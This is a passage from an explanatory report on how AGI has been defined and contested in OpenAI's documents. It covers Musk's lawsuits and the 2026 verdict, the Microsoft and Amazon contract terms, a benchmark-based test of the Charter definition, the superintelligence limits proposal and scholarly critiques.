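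Musk also had to address the board's authority to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He argued that the directors who took over after the crisis of November 2023 owed their seats to Altman and Microsoft, and would always find a reason to delay that decision. AGI, he said, would be like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always "a day away". He therefore asked the court to rule that GPT-4 and OpenAI's next models were AGI, including Q*, a secret project he knew of only from press reports. He also asked for orders that OpenAI keep making its research public and stop using its assets for Microsoft's financial benefit.

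OpenAI responded to Musk's lawsuit within a week. "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk," its lawyers wrote in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024). They argued that the documents Musk cited, a certificate of incorporation and a few emails, contained no promises to him. They denied in passing that GPT-4 was AGI, and warned that if a court granted Musk's requests, it would have to keep supervising OpenAI.

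Siegler, in *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, pointed out that a jury might have had to define AGI. He also quoted Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, who thought Musk made a compelling case that OpenAI had abandoned its roots but lacked standing, the legal right to sue. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, so no judge ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

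Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI looks wrong now, because GPT-4 scored only 27% on the test of human abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues. His claim that Microsoft's licence didn't cover GPT-4 may also have been wrong, because OpenAI released the model two months after the January 2023 agreement, which Musk's own lawyer said had given Microsoft access to AGI.

Musk's objection to letting OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached has held up better. The board announced no finding of AGI before OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their revenue terms in April 2026, although an honest board might also have concluded that no model qualified. The expert panel introduced in October 2025 would not have solved the problem Musk described, because it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI.

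### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. By November the case had grown to 26 claims, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). His co-plaintiffs were xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. The defendants now included Microsoft and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was named because he had not responded to the plaintiffs' efforts to have him join them.

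The most important new claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust exists when a donor gives property intending the recipient to hold it for a charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. This claim suited Musk better than a contract claim because he didn't have to show that he and OpenAI had made a bargain, though he still had to show that he had intended a trust with a specific purpose.

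In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She noted that Musk had only emails, not a contract or gift document, but Courthouse News reported that she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. Fortune (2025) quoted her as saying that if there was a trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". She also accepted that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", according to Local News Matters, and offered an early trial on that part of the case.

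OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of a campaign to damage it. In that filing, OpenAI (2025) said it had had "one mission" since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. In an October motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was "no charitable trust for Musk to enforce". The two positions are compatible, since a charity can have a mission without owing it to any particular donor, but together they imply that a founder who funded the mission had no more power to enforce it than a stranger.

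That same month, Musk dropped his claim for breach of an implied contract, the last version of the founding agreement in his case. The judge had required him to choose among his claims, and he chose unjust enrichment instead, under which a defendant must return gains that it would be unfair to keep.

In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers let the main claims go to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, discusses at length OpenAI's argument that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. California's Supreme Court had ruled in 1964 that people with a "special interest" in a charity could sue alongside the attorney general, partly because one official could not practically police every charity. In 2005 a state appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest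 surgery that the University of California, Los Angeles had not filled with someone who met the donor's conditions. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue as well.

That donor had a stronger case than Musk on the terms of the gift, because the donor had specified the conditions and which medical schools should get the money if the university failed to meet them. Musk had given about $38 million for a much vaguer purpose. He had also given it indirectly, through a charity linked to Y Combinator and through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money once a donor hands it over. OpenAI argued that this ended his connection to the gifts, but the judge did not dismiss the claim on that ground.

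Musk's best evidence came from private writings. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they formed a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". In March 2018, Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans" for a commercial venture. Both men evidently thought donors expected a nonprofit. But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which makes it harder to believe that he donated on the condition that OpenAI never become a business.

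| Claim | What Musk had to show | Did it depend on the meaning of AGI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was outside Microsoft's licence | GPT-4 was AGI | Yes | Withdrawn in June 2024 |
| Breach of contract | OpenAI made him a binding promise | Only slightly | Withdrawn in 2024; implied version given up in October 2025 |
| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders deceived him | No | Dropped two days before trial |
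| Breach of charitable trust | His gifts created a trust, and OpenAI broke it | No | Dismissed as too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants made unfair gains | No | Dismissed as too late |
| Antitrust | OpenAI and Microsoft restrained competition | No | Left for a possible second phase |

The date for the fraud claims comes from AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The only claim against Microsoft that reached trial was that it had aided and abetted a breach.

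### Why the jury heard little about AGI

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted up to $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. The jurors had to consider what the founders had agreed about Musk's money and what OpenAI had done with it. Neither those questions nor the remedies required anyone to decide what AGI was or whether it existed. A finding that a model was AGI would also have had much less effect than in 2024, because Microsoft's licence had included post-AGI models since October 2025.

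OpenAI's countersuit shows how little the exact wording of the AGI definition now mattered. It described AGI as "highly advanced" systems that are "generally smarter than humans", although the Charter definition says "highly autonomous" and does not mention being smarter. That difference could have been important in a dispute over Microsoft's licence.

Gonzalez Rogers also told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI, The Information reported. When jurors asked about AI safety, she did not let the lawyers respond, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building his own for-profit AI company.

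Her approach kept the trial to three weeks, but it would have been hard to maintain if the case had depended on whether OpenAI had served its mission. OpenAI argued in its defence that it needed a for-profit business to compete with Google. Whether that was good for humanity depends partly on how dangerous AGI is and whether investors would make its developers less careful. At trial, AGI came up mainly as a motive. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", and used this to explain his concern about Musk's attempts to gain control.

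### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, because judges normally decide claims of this kind themselves. Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

The Decoder (2026) noted that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted too badly to deserve a remedy by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

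Musk had three years to sue. Because he filed the federal case in August 2024, he needed to show that he had no good reason to suspect a breach before August 2021. He said he realised there had been a breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

Musk's earlier conduct made that difficult to believe. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In his favour, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had found no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap, or that OpenAI had moved nearly all of the nonprofit's assets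 into the new company. But in California the limitations period generally starts when someone has reason to suspect wrongdoing, even if they don't yet know the details.

Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge thought he might struggle on appeal, because the timing was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. On 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). No ruling on an appeal is publicly known. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial.

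### Whether a mission can bind a laboratory

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The dispute over purpose is real. OpenAI's original certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to funding AI research and distributing the technology, and a for-profit company can do both. But the certificate also says that OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person", which is harder to reconcile with Brockman's stake of about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers noted that the nonprofit's own stake was worth roughly $200 billion. A court that reached the merits would have had to decide whether a charity that becomes rich keeps faith with its donors if it also makes its leaders extremely rich.

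The rulings on standing give other donors some encouragement, but they do not bind other judges, and the Ninth Circuit could reject them. They also do not extend standing to people who never gave OpenAI money. Although the mission is supposed to benefit everyone, the public still depends on the attorneys general to enforce it.

The time limit for suing is a particular problem for a mission about AGI. OpenAI changed in stages over several years and announced many of them. A donor who sued in 2019 could have pointed to a new corporate structure but not to any AGI taken from the public by investors, and a court might have found the complaint premature. A donor who waited until the technology was valuable risked being too late, as Musk was. The restructuring of October 2025 is recent enough that another early donor might still challenge it, but OpenAI would presumably reply that the restructuring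 only continued a change announced in 2019.

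## 2026: the end of the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026, the day the trial of Musk's lawsuit opened. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI was reached, and its share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. The amendment ended the exclusivity immediately and gave the revenue share a fixed end date, so neither depends on AGI any longer.

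### The amended terms

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the amendment in almost identical words, without publishing the contract.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 | Does AGI still affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive | No |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but Azure gets products first | No |
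| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap | No |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None | No |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that is earlier | No change announced | Possibly |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft's use of OpenAI's work to build AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | No change announced | Possibly |

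OpenAI must still offer its products on Azure first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took this exception to apply if Microsoft is either unable or unwilling to support them. The literal wording is narrower and lets OpenAI offer a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft both can't and won't support it.

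The companies did not announce the size of the cap on OpenAI's payments. In May, The Information put it at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. The Standard's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion* reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the figure and that neither company had responded to its questions. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gave an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. By these figures, OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion without the cap, unless the panel had verified AGI in the meantime.

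These figures give a rough idea of what OpenAI gave up by removing AGI from the revenue terms. Suppose it would have paid the $135 billion in yearly amounts rising evenly from $9 billion in 2026 to $45 billion in 2030, and that the cap counts only payments from 2026 onwards. OpenAI would have paid $27 billion by the end of 2027 and passed the $38 billion cap around the end of May 2028. The old terms would have been cheaper for OpenAI only if the panel had verified AGI before then. Someone very confident that AGI would arrive in 2027 might have kept the old terms if they were also confident that the panel would agree.

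### What the companies did and did not confirm

Neither company mentioned AGI in the announcement. Observers inferred that the clause had ended because the announcement said payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the clause was dead, but added "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley also wrote that the AGI condition was gone.

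A finding of AGI can no longer stop the revenue-share payments, which continue regardless of technological progress, or end Microsoft's exclusivity, which has already ended. But the October 2025 terms that OpenAI announced also tied Microsoft's research rights and the compute thresholds to AGI, and the companies did not mention either in April. If they did not change those terms, the contract still defines AGI and provides for a panel to verify it, but much less depends on the panel's finding.

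In February the companies publicly assured investors and customers that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later they gave no comparable account of either. It is therefore safer to say that AGI no longer affects the main commercial terms than to say that it has disappeared from the contract.

### What each company gained

OpenAI obtained much of what a verified AGI would have given it, without building one. It can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and its payments to Microsoft are capped. The cap may also make OpenAI more attractive to investors if it goes public.

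The freedom to use other clouds mattered because OpenAI had already agreed to sell through Amazon. In February the two companies had worked around Microsoft's exclusivity by distinguishing between two kinds of service. According to GeekWire, Microsoft kept exclusive hosting of "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which a program sends a request, receives an answer and the connection ends. Amazon would offer a "stateful" service, in which AI agents remember earlier work. Foley recalled that Microsoft had "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but had not taken legal action. After April, the companies no longer had to argue about whether a product was stateless or stateful.

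Microsoft gained protection against a declaration of AGI that would have cut off its income. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, kept its licence through 2032 and remained a major shareholder. It mainly gave up exclusivity, which had become less valuable as customers wanted a choice of models. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said Microsoft could now "pick the best of the best models" while OpenAI had to compete for the cloud companies' business. His colleague Wes Miller thought the amendment would help distract regulators worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

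### Amazon's $35 billion and the redacted milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included an AGI milestone of a different kind. On 27 February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Before the companies settled the terms, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes had reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the investment could depend on a stock market listing or on OpenAI reaching AGI. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* said the terms were "still being negotiated", so the reporting is better evidence of what the companies discussed than of what they signed.

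Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a signed letter it filed with the American securities regulator, allowed Amazon to buy any or all of the remaining shares at any time. It required Amazon to buy all of them if OpenAI gave notice of a listing, or within five business days of receiving a "Mandatory Funding Notice". Amazon redacted the definition of the event that would allow OpenAI to send that notice, which could have been AGI, a sales target or the result of a technical test.

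Amazon also redacted a condition headed "Specified Event(s)" and conditions on the companies' commercial agreements. GeekWire found that the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their unpublished collaboration agreement. GeekWire described the AGI milestone as speculation.

Sam Altman's apparent denial does not rule out an AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Amazon. In an interview that CNBC (2026) transcribed, Andrew Ross Sorkin asked whether any of OpenAI's new deals had "AGI term limits" like Microsoft's. Altman replied that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But the reported milestone would have required Amazon to invest more rather than ending the deal, so Altman's answer could be true even if the contract contained it.

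Altman said OpenAI was avoiding such deals because AGI now seemed "like a near term thing". Unlike Microsoft in 2019, a new partner that expected AGI within a few years would be buying rights that might end soon after it paid for them.

An AGI milestone would also have given OpenAI a new incentive to declare AGI early, because doing so would have brought in up to $35 billion. If the Amazon and Microsoft contracts had defined AGI differently, OpenAI could have reached it under one contract but not the other.

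Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

The payments are poor evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other milestone. A mandatory notice would normally have required Amazon to buy everything at once, so the $13.7 billion looks like a voluntary purchase, although the letter also allowed partial purchases when the law prevented a full one. The final $21.3 billion could have followed a notice, but 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, published on a Chinese financial site, says that OpenAI had met neither milestone. It says Amazon agreed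 to pay in full only after the April amendment had cleared the way for its cloud business to serve OpenAI, and it describes the unlisted milestone as a major technical breakthrough. If it summarises the report correctly, Amazon cared more about access to OpenAI's products than about whether OpenAI had made the breakthrough.

### Testing the Charter definition in late 2026

Whether current AI meets the Charter's definition of AGI is easier to ask now that so little money depends on the answer. The definition requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Exams and competitions are a poor guide to this because few people do them for a living. Two measurements from November 2026 come closer to paid work.

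*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The other measurement comes from OpenAI itself. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can do, which raises the rate, and completing a task is a lower standard than doing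 it better than a person. Most of the researchers' projects also take much longer than four hours.

The freelance figure is the better starting point for an estimate, because it covers more kinds of work and compares the results with those of professionals. It needs to be scaled down, however, since freelancers on the index work remotely and most people don't. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, estimated that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. (OpenAI's 46% is a coincidence.)

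If Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of the work in those jobs and none of the work in any others, it would match them on 19% of American work measured by wages (0.413 × 0.46). The result depends heavily on what "most" refers to.

| What "most" refers to | Estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 | If AI could do all remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Work measured by wages | 19% | 46% |
| Work measured by number of jobs | 15% | 37% |
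| Only work that people can do from home | 41% | 100% |

AI that outperformed people at every remote job would still be four percentage points short of half of economically valuable work, measured by wages. To reach half, it would also need to outperform people at about 7% of the remaining work, or about 21% if work is measured by number of jobs. But if "economically valuable work" means only remote work, Claude Fable 5.2 is less than nine points from the halfway mark, and the best score has risen by almost 39 points in about a year.

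The 19% is only a rough illustration. It is probably too high, because freelance projects usually have a clear brief and a finished product, whereas a manager or a teacher may spend months dealing with the same people. The index also counts ties, although the Charter requires AI to outperform people. Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The calculation leaves out the paperwork that AI could take over from nurses and electricians, and it ignores that AI may work faster or more cheaply. Dingel and Neiman also found that people in poorer countries can do fewer jobs from home, so an estimate for the whole world would probably be lower than the American one.

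The same average score can also come from different distributions of successes. If the model succeeded at 41% of the projects in every remote occupation, it would not outperform people at most of the work in any of them. If it succeeded at every project in some occupations and none in the others, it might outperform people at all the work in two-fifths of the occupations.

The Charter's plural "systems" might make the definition easier to meet. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded only at projects that Claude Fable 5.2 failed, the two together would complete about 62%. This is very unlikely, because strong models tend to succeed at the same projects, but the pair would exceed 41% if each completed even one project that the other failed. The singular "system" in the 2019 contract would not have allowed the two models' results to be combined.

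On this evidence, current AI does not meet the Charter definition under any of the three readings of "most", and an expert panel would have had good reason to reject a declaration of AGI in late 2026. AI could meet the remote-only reading within another release or two. The readings that include all work could take longer to meet, because they require progress in jobs that people do in person.

### From AGI to superintelligence

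OpenAI's leaders had begun to rely less on the term AGI well before the April amendment. Altman questioned its usefulness in 2025, and in February 2026 he told CNBC that people now "define it in different ways". But AGI is still in OpenAI's mission, which the company's *Built for broad benefit* repeats.

The day before the amendment, OpenAI published five principles by Altman: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He repeated the mission without defining AGI. He warned that power could become concentrated in a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence", and said OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He did not explain how AGI, superintelligence and "truly general AI" differ.

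The principle of adaptability allows OpenAI to change its positions as it learns more, and Altman promised to be open about when and why it does so. For example, he said OpenAI might have to give up some empowerment for more resilience during some period. He also expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could mean a pause, but he gave no example of when one would be needed.

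"Superintelligence" was already prominent in OpenAI's other publications. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. On 6 April OpenAI published a 13-page paper on taxes, working hours and other policies for a world with superintelligence. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (Goldman, 2026) explained the term as AI that can outperform the smartest humans.

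This sets a higher bar than the Charter does but is no easier to apply, because Goldman's explanation doesn't specify what the AI must outperform the smartest humans at. Altman wrote in *Ten years* that OpenAI already had an AI better than most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions, so he must mean considerably more than that by superintelligence. The newer term's practical advantage for OpenAI is that no publicly known contract makes a payment or licence depend on it.

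On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed to base rules for every leading laboratory on superintelligence. They wrote in OpenAI's statement that AI should give people more power and leave them in control of the future, which they gave as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

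In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The model gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that comes next in the text, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

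Perplexity is much easier to calculate than the share of paid work that a model can do. But the score depends on the text, so laboratories would have to agree on passages that none of their models had seen in training. Perplexity is also an odd basis for a limit "relative to people". Language models already predict text better than people do, but still fail at most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Two models with the same perplexity might also differ greatly in how well they use tools or carry out long tasks. OpenAI calls the score its "closest approximation of model IQ", but proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

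Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if laboratories eventually agree on thresholds, because a company without adequate safeguards would then have to stop at one. Until they agree, OpenAI can endorse the principle and keep training more capable models.

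OpenAI argued that shared rules would prevent careful laboratories from falling behind, and that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) was unimpressed that the head of a leading laboratory was asking for limits on its own technology. He also reported that on the same day Anthropic said it would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The 14-day wait is short, but Anthropic can begin it without its competitors' agreement and without anyone first deciding whether the new model is AGI or superintelligence.

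## How scholars of technology and critics read the documents

OpenAI's leaders used to write about AGI and now write about superintelligence, but the future they describe is much the same. In both versions, a few companies build machines that surpass people, and everyone benefits. Scholars of science and technology study how visions like this win support and persist when the vocabulary changes. Some critics of the AI companies argue that talk of AGI hides contested values and gives the labs power over other people's lives.

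### National visions and a company's charter

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in 2009 in their work on nations. Nerlich (2015) quotes their definition of these as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that are reflected in how a country designs and carries out its scientific projects. For example, American officials presented nuclear power as a dangerous technology that the state would contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a way to build a developed nation.

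Jasanoff broadened the idea in 2015. BSLS's *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, eds., Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), a book review, quotes the newer definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, the change let scholars apply the term to companies and social movements. A vision may start with a few people close to a technology, but it becomes an imaginary only if a wider community adopts it. Once people have built it into laws, budgets and organisations, it is embedded and can continue without anyone arguing for it again.

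Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that the idea fits companies, even though they lack a government's democratic authority, because a company's vision can also set the terms on which people discuss a technology and make one organisation look like its natural guardian. The main difference from a government is that the public can't vote a company out.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter easily meets part of the 2015 definition, because it describes a desirable future and OpenAI made it public. It also has some institutional support, from the agreements that OpenAI's first investors and staff signed and from California's requirement that OpenAI keep publishing it.

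There is less evidence that people outside OpenAI share the Charter's vision. The attorneys general enforced OpenAI's mission because it was a charity's legal purpose, and they would have had the same duty if the charity had a different purpose. An investor's signature is also weak evidence of what the investor believes.

The Charter would look like ordinary publicity if OpenAI could abandon its promises without losing staff, money or a regulator's consent. The evidence so far is mixed. Sam Altman's principles of April 2026 left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project, and OpenAI suffered no obvious loss. But when OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control of its business, officials and campaigners forced it to change the plan. The nonprofit's control, which charity law supported, was much harder to abandon than the promise to stop competing.

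### Promises that become requirements

The sociology of expectations deals with more specific claims about what a technology will do. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, found that "promises are converted into requirements", using the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as one example. An engineer says that something will soon be possible. Managers and governments worry that a competitor will get there first, so they fund the work and set targets. The engineer then has to deliver what had been only a hopeful forecast, and rivals have to keep up.

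Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations about a product matter most before it has proved its value, because investors have little else to judge it by. Nerlich (2017) describes people making investments in the present that bring an imagined future closer. The study of expectations was a recognised field by 2006, when Borup, Brown and colleagues introduced a journal issue on it in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

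Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is a good test of the theory. In 2023 Anthropic said its view of AI's future could be completely wrong. By late 2026 it had committed hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly for computing, and was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI systems could help build better ones. Anthropic now needed to achieve what it had once forecast in order to stay in business, and its suppliers in turn had to build data centres for Anthropic.

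The theory would be wrong about Anthropic if ordinary demand, rather than a vision of the future, explained the spending. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so some of the computing was surely for customers it already had or could reasonably expect. But the commitments were so much larger than its revenue that they are hard to justify without expecting much more capable models or many more buyers. The published figures do not separate spending to meet ordinary demand from spending based on those larger expectations.

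### Descriptions that change what they describe

Performativity is the idea that describing something can help make the description true. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI threatens human survival, relates it to the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948. In Merton's example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

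Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie applied similar reasoning to economics. MacKenzie studied a formula for pricing financial options. As traders in Chicago began to use the formula, market prices moved closer to the prices it gave. MacKenzie also allowed that using a model can make the world less like it.

The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was performative in the limited sense that a declaration by OpenAI's board could make a model AGI under the contract. A further claim is that writing AGI into the contract helped bring AGI about. The clause may have done so by letting OpenAI accept Microsoft's money while telling its staff and donors that AGI was not for sale.

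Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, a critical history of today's AI products, point out that a contractual AGI threshold changes OpenAI's and Microsoft's incentives "even when the technical reality remains unchanged". They think it may reward delay, vagueness about what models can do, and shifting definitions. OpenAI's unpublished paper on five levels of AI may be an example. If the sources who said it was unpublished because of the Microsoft relationship were right, the AGI clause in the companies' contract made OpenAI less willing to define AGI.

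Showing that the clause helped OpenAI build AGI would require evidence that OpenAI could not have raised the money or kept its researchers without it. Models kept improving after Microsoft and OpenAI removed AGI from the revenue terms in April 2026, which is some evidence that the clause was not needed. But by then OpenAI had revenue and several large investors, so the clause might still have been important in 2019. The evidence that the clause affected how OpenAI talked about AGI is stronger than the evidence that it brought AGI closer.

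### What researchers found in the labs' own writing

Barkett tested the idea of a corporate imaginary on two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording supports someone's authority. Altman's essay has about 1,000 words and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's has about 10,000 and sounds more like science, but Barkett found the same four techniques in both.

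Each author stands apart from the hype, then makes enormous forecasts. Amodei, for example, complains about prophets before predicting that people may live twice as long. Each also presents AGI as the next step in human history. When Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", he seems to treat the destination as settled before anyone has decided to go there. The authors acknowledge risks but don't adjust their forecasts to account for them. They also describe a future that seems to depend on their own companies, while hardly mentioning those companies' commercial interests.

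Barkett argues that the similarity between competitors' essays suggests that the companies' position in the world produces this kind of writing, whatever their leaders intend. A simpler explanation is that Amodei used to work at OpenAI, so the two men may write alike because they learned to think about AGI in the same place. Barkett also considers whether the essays are signals to investors and regulators, and replies that they help create the role of "steward" from which the companies then speak. A reading of two essays can't decide between these explanations. Barkett acknowledges that it shows an attempt to establish a vision, but not how readers received it.

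Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied a much larger body of OpenAI's public documents. They coded the ethical themes by hand and used software to measure how topics changed over time, analyzing texts for the general public separately from those for academics. They found that safety and risk dominated, and that OpenAI rarely used the frameworks or vocabulary of academic ethics. The Charter fits this pattern, with a principle on long-term safety but none on privacy or discrimination.

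For *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X, written in the weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. They mapped which hashtags and accounts appeared together, then read the most prominent posts in each group. On LinkedIn, many people treated Altman as a returning hero and AGI as a coming event. Others thought AI needed rules but that the industry could write them better than governments could.

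On X, Stanusch and Rogers also found demands for urgent government regulation and complaints about racism and male dominance in the industry. They concluded that the industry's "monopolization of the future is not (yet) complete". Their sample doesn't measure how common each view was, because they chose the X accounts from organisations that turned up in searches for phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI justice". But it does show that people were offering competing visions even when attention was focused on OpenAI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) likewise treats AI risk as a contest between several imaginaries. It compares manifestos from rival groups, including people who fear AGI will cause a catastrophe and accelerationists, who want faster development.

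### The values inside a definition

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues from universities, companies and nonprofits (2025) argue that a whole field should not pursue a single distant and disputed goal. They describe six "traps" that the focus on AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Researchers working from the definition in OpenAI's Charter would try to build rather different machines from those working from the definitions used at Google DeepMind.

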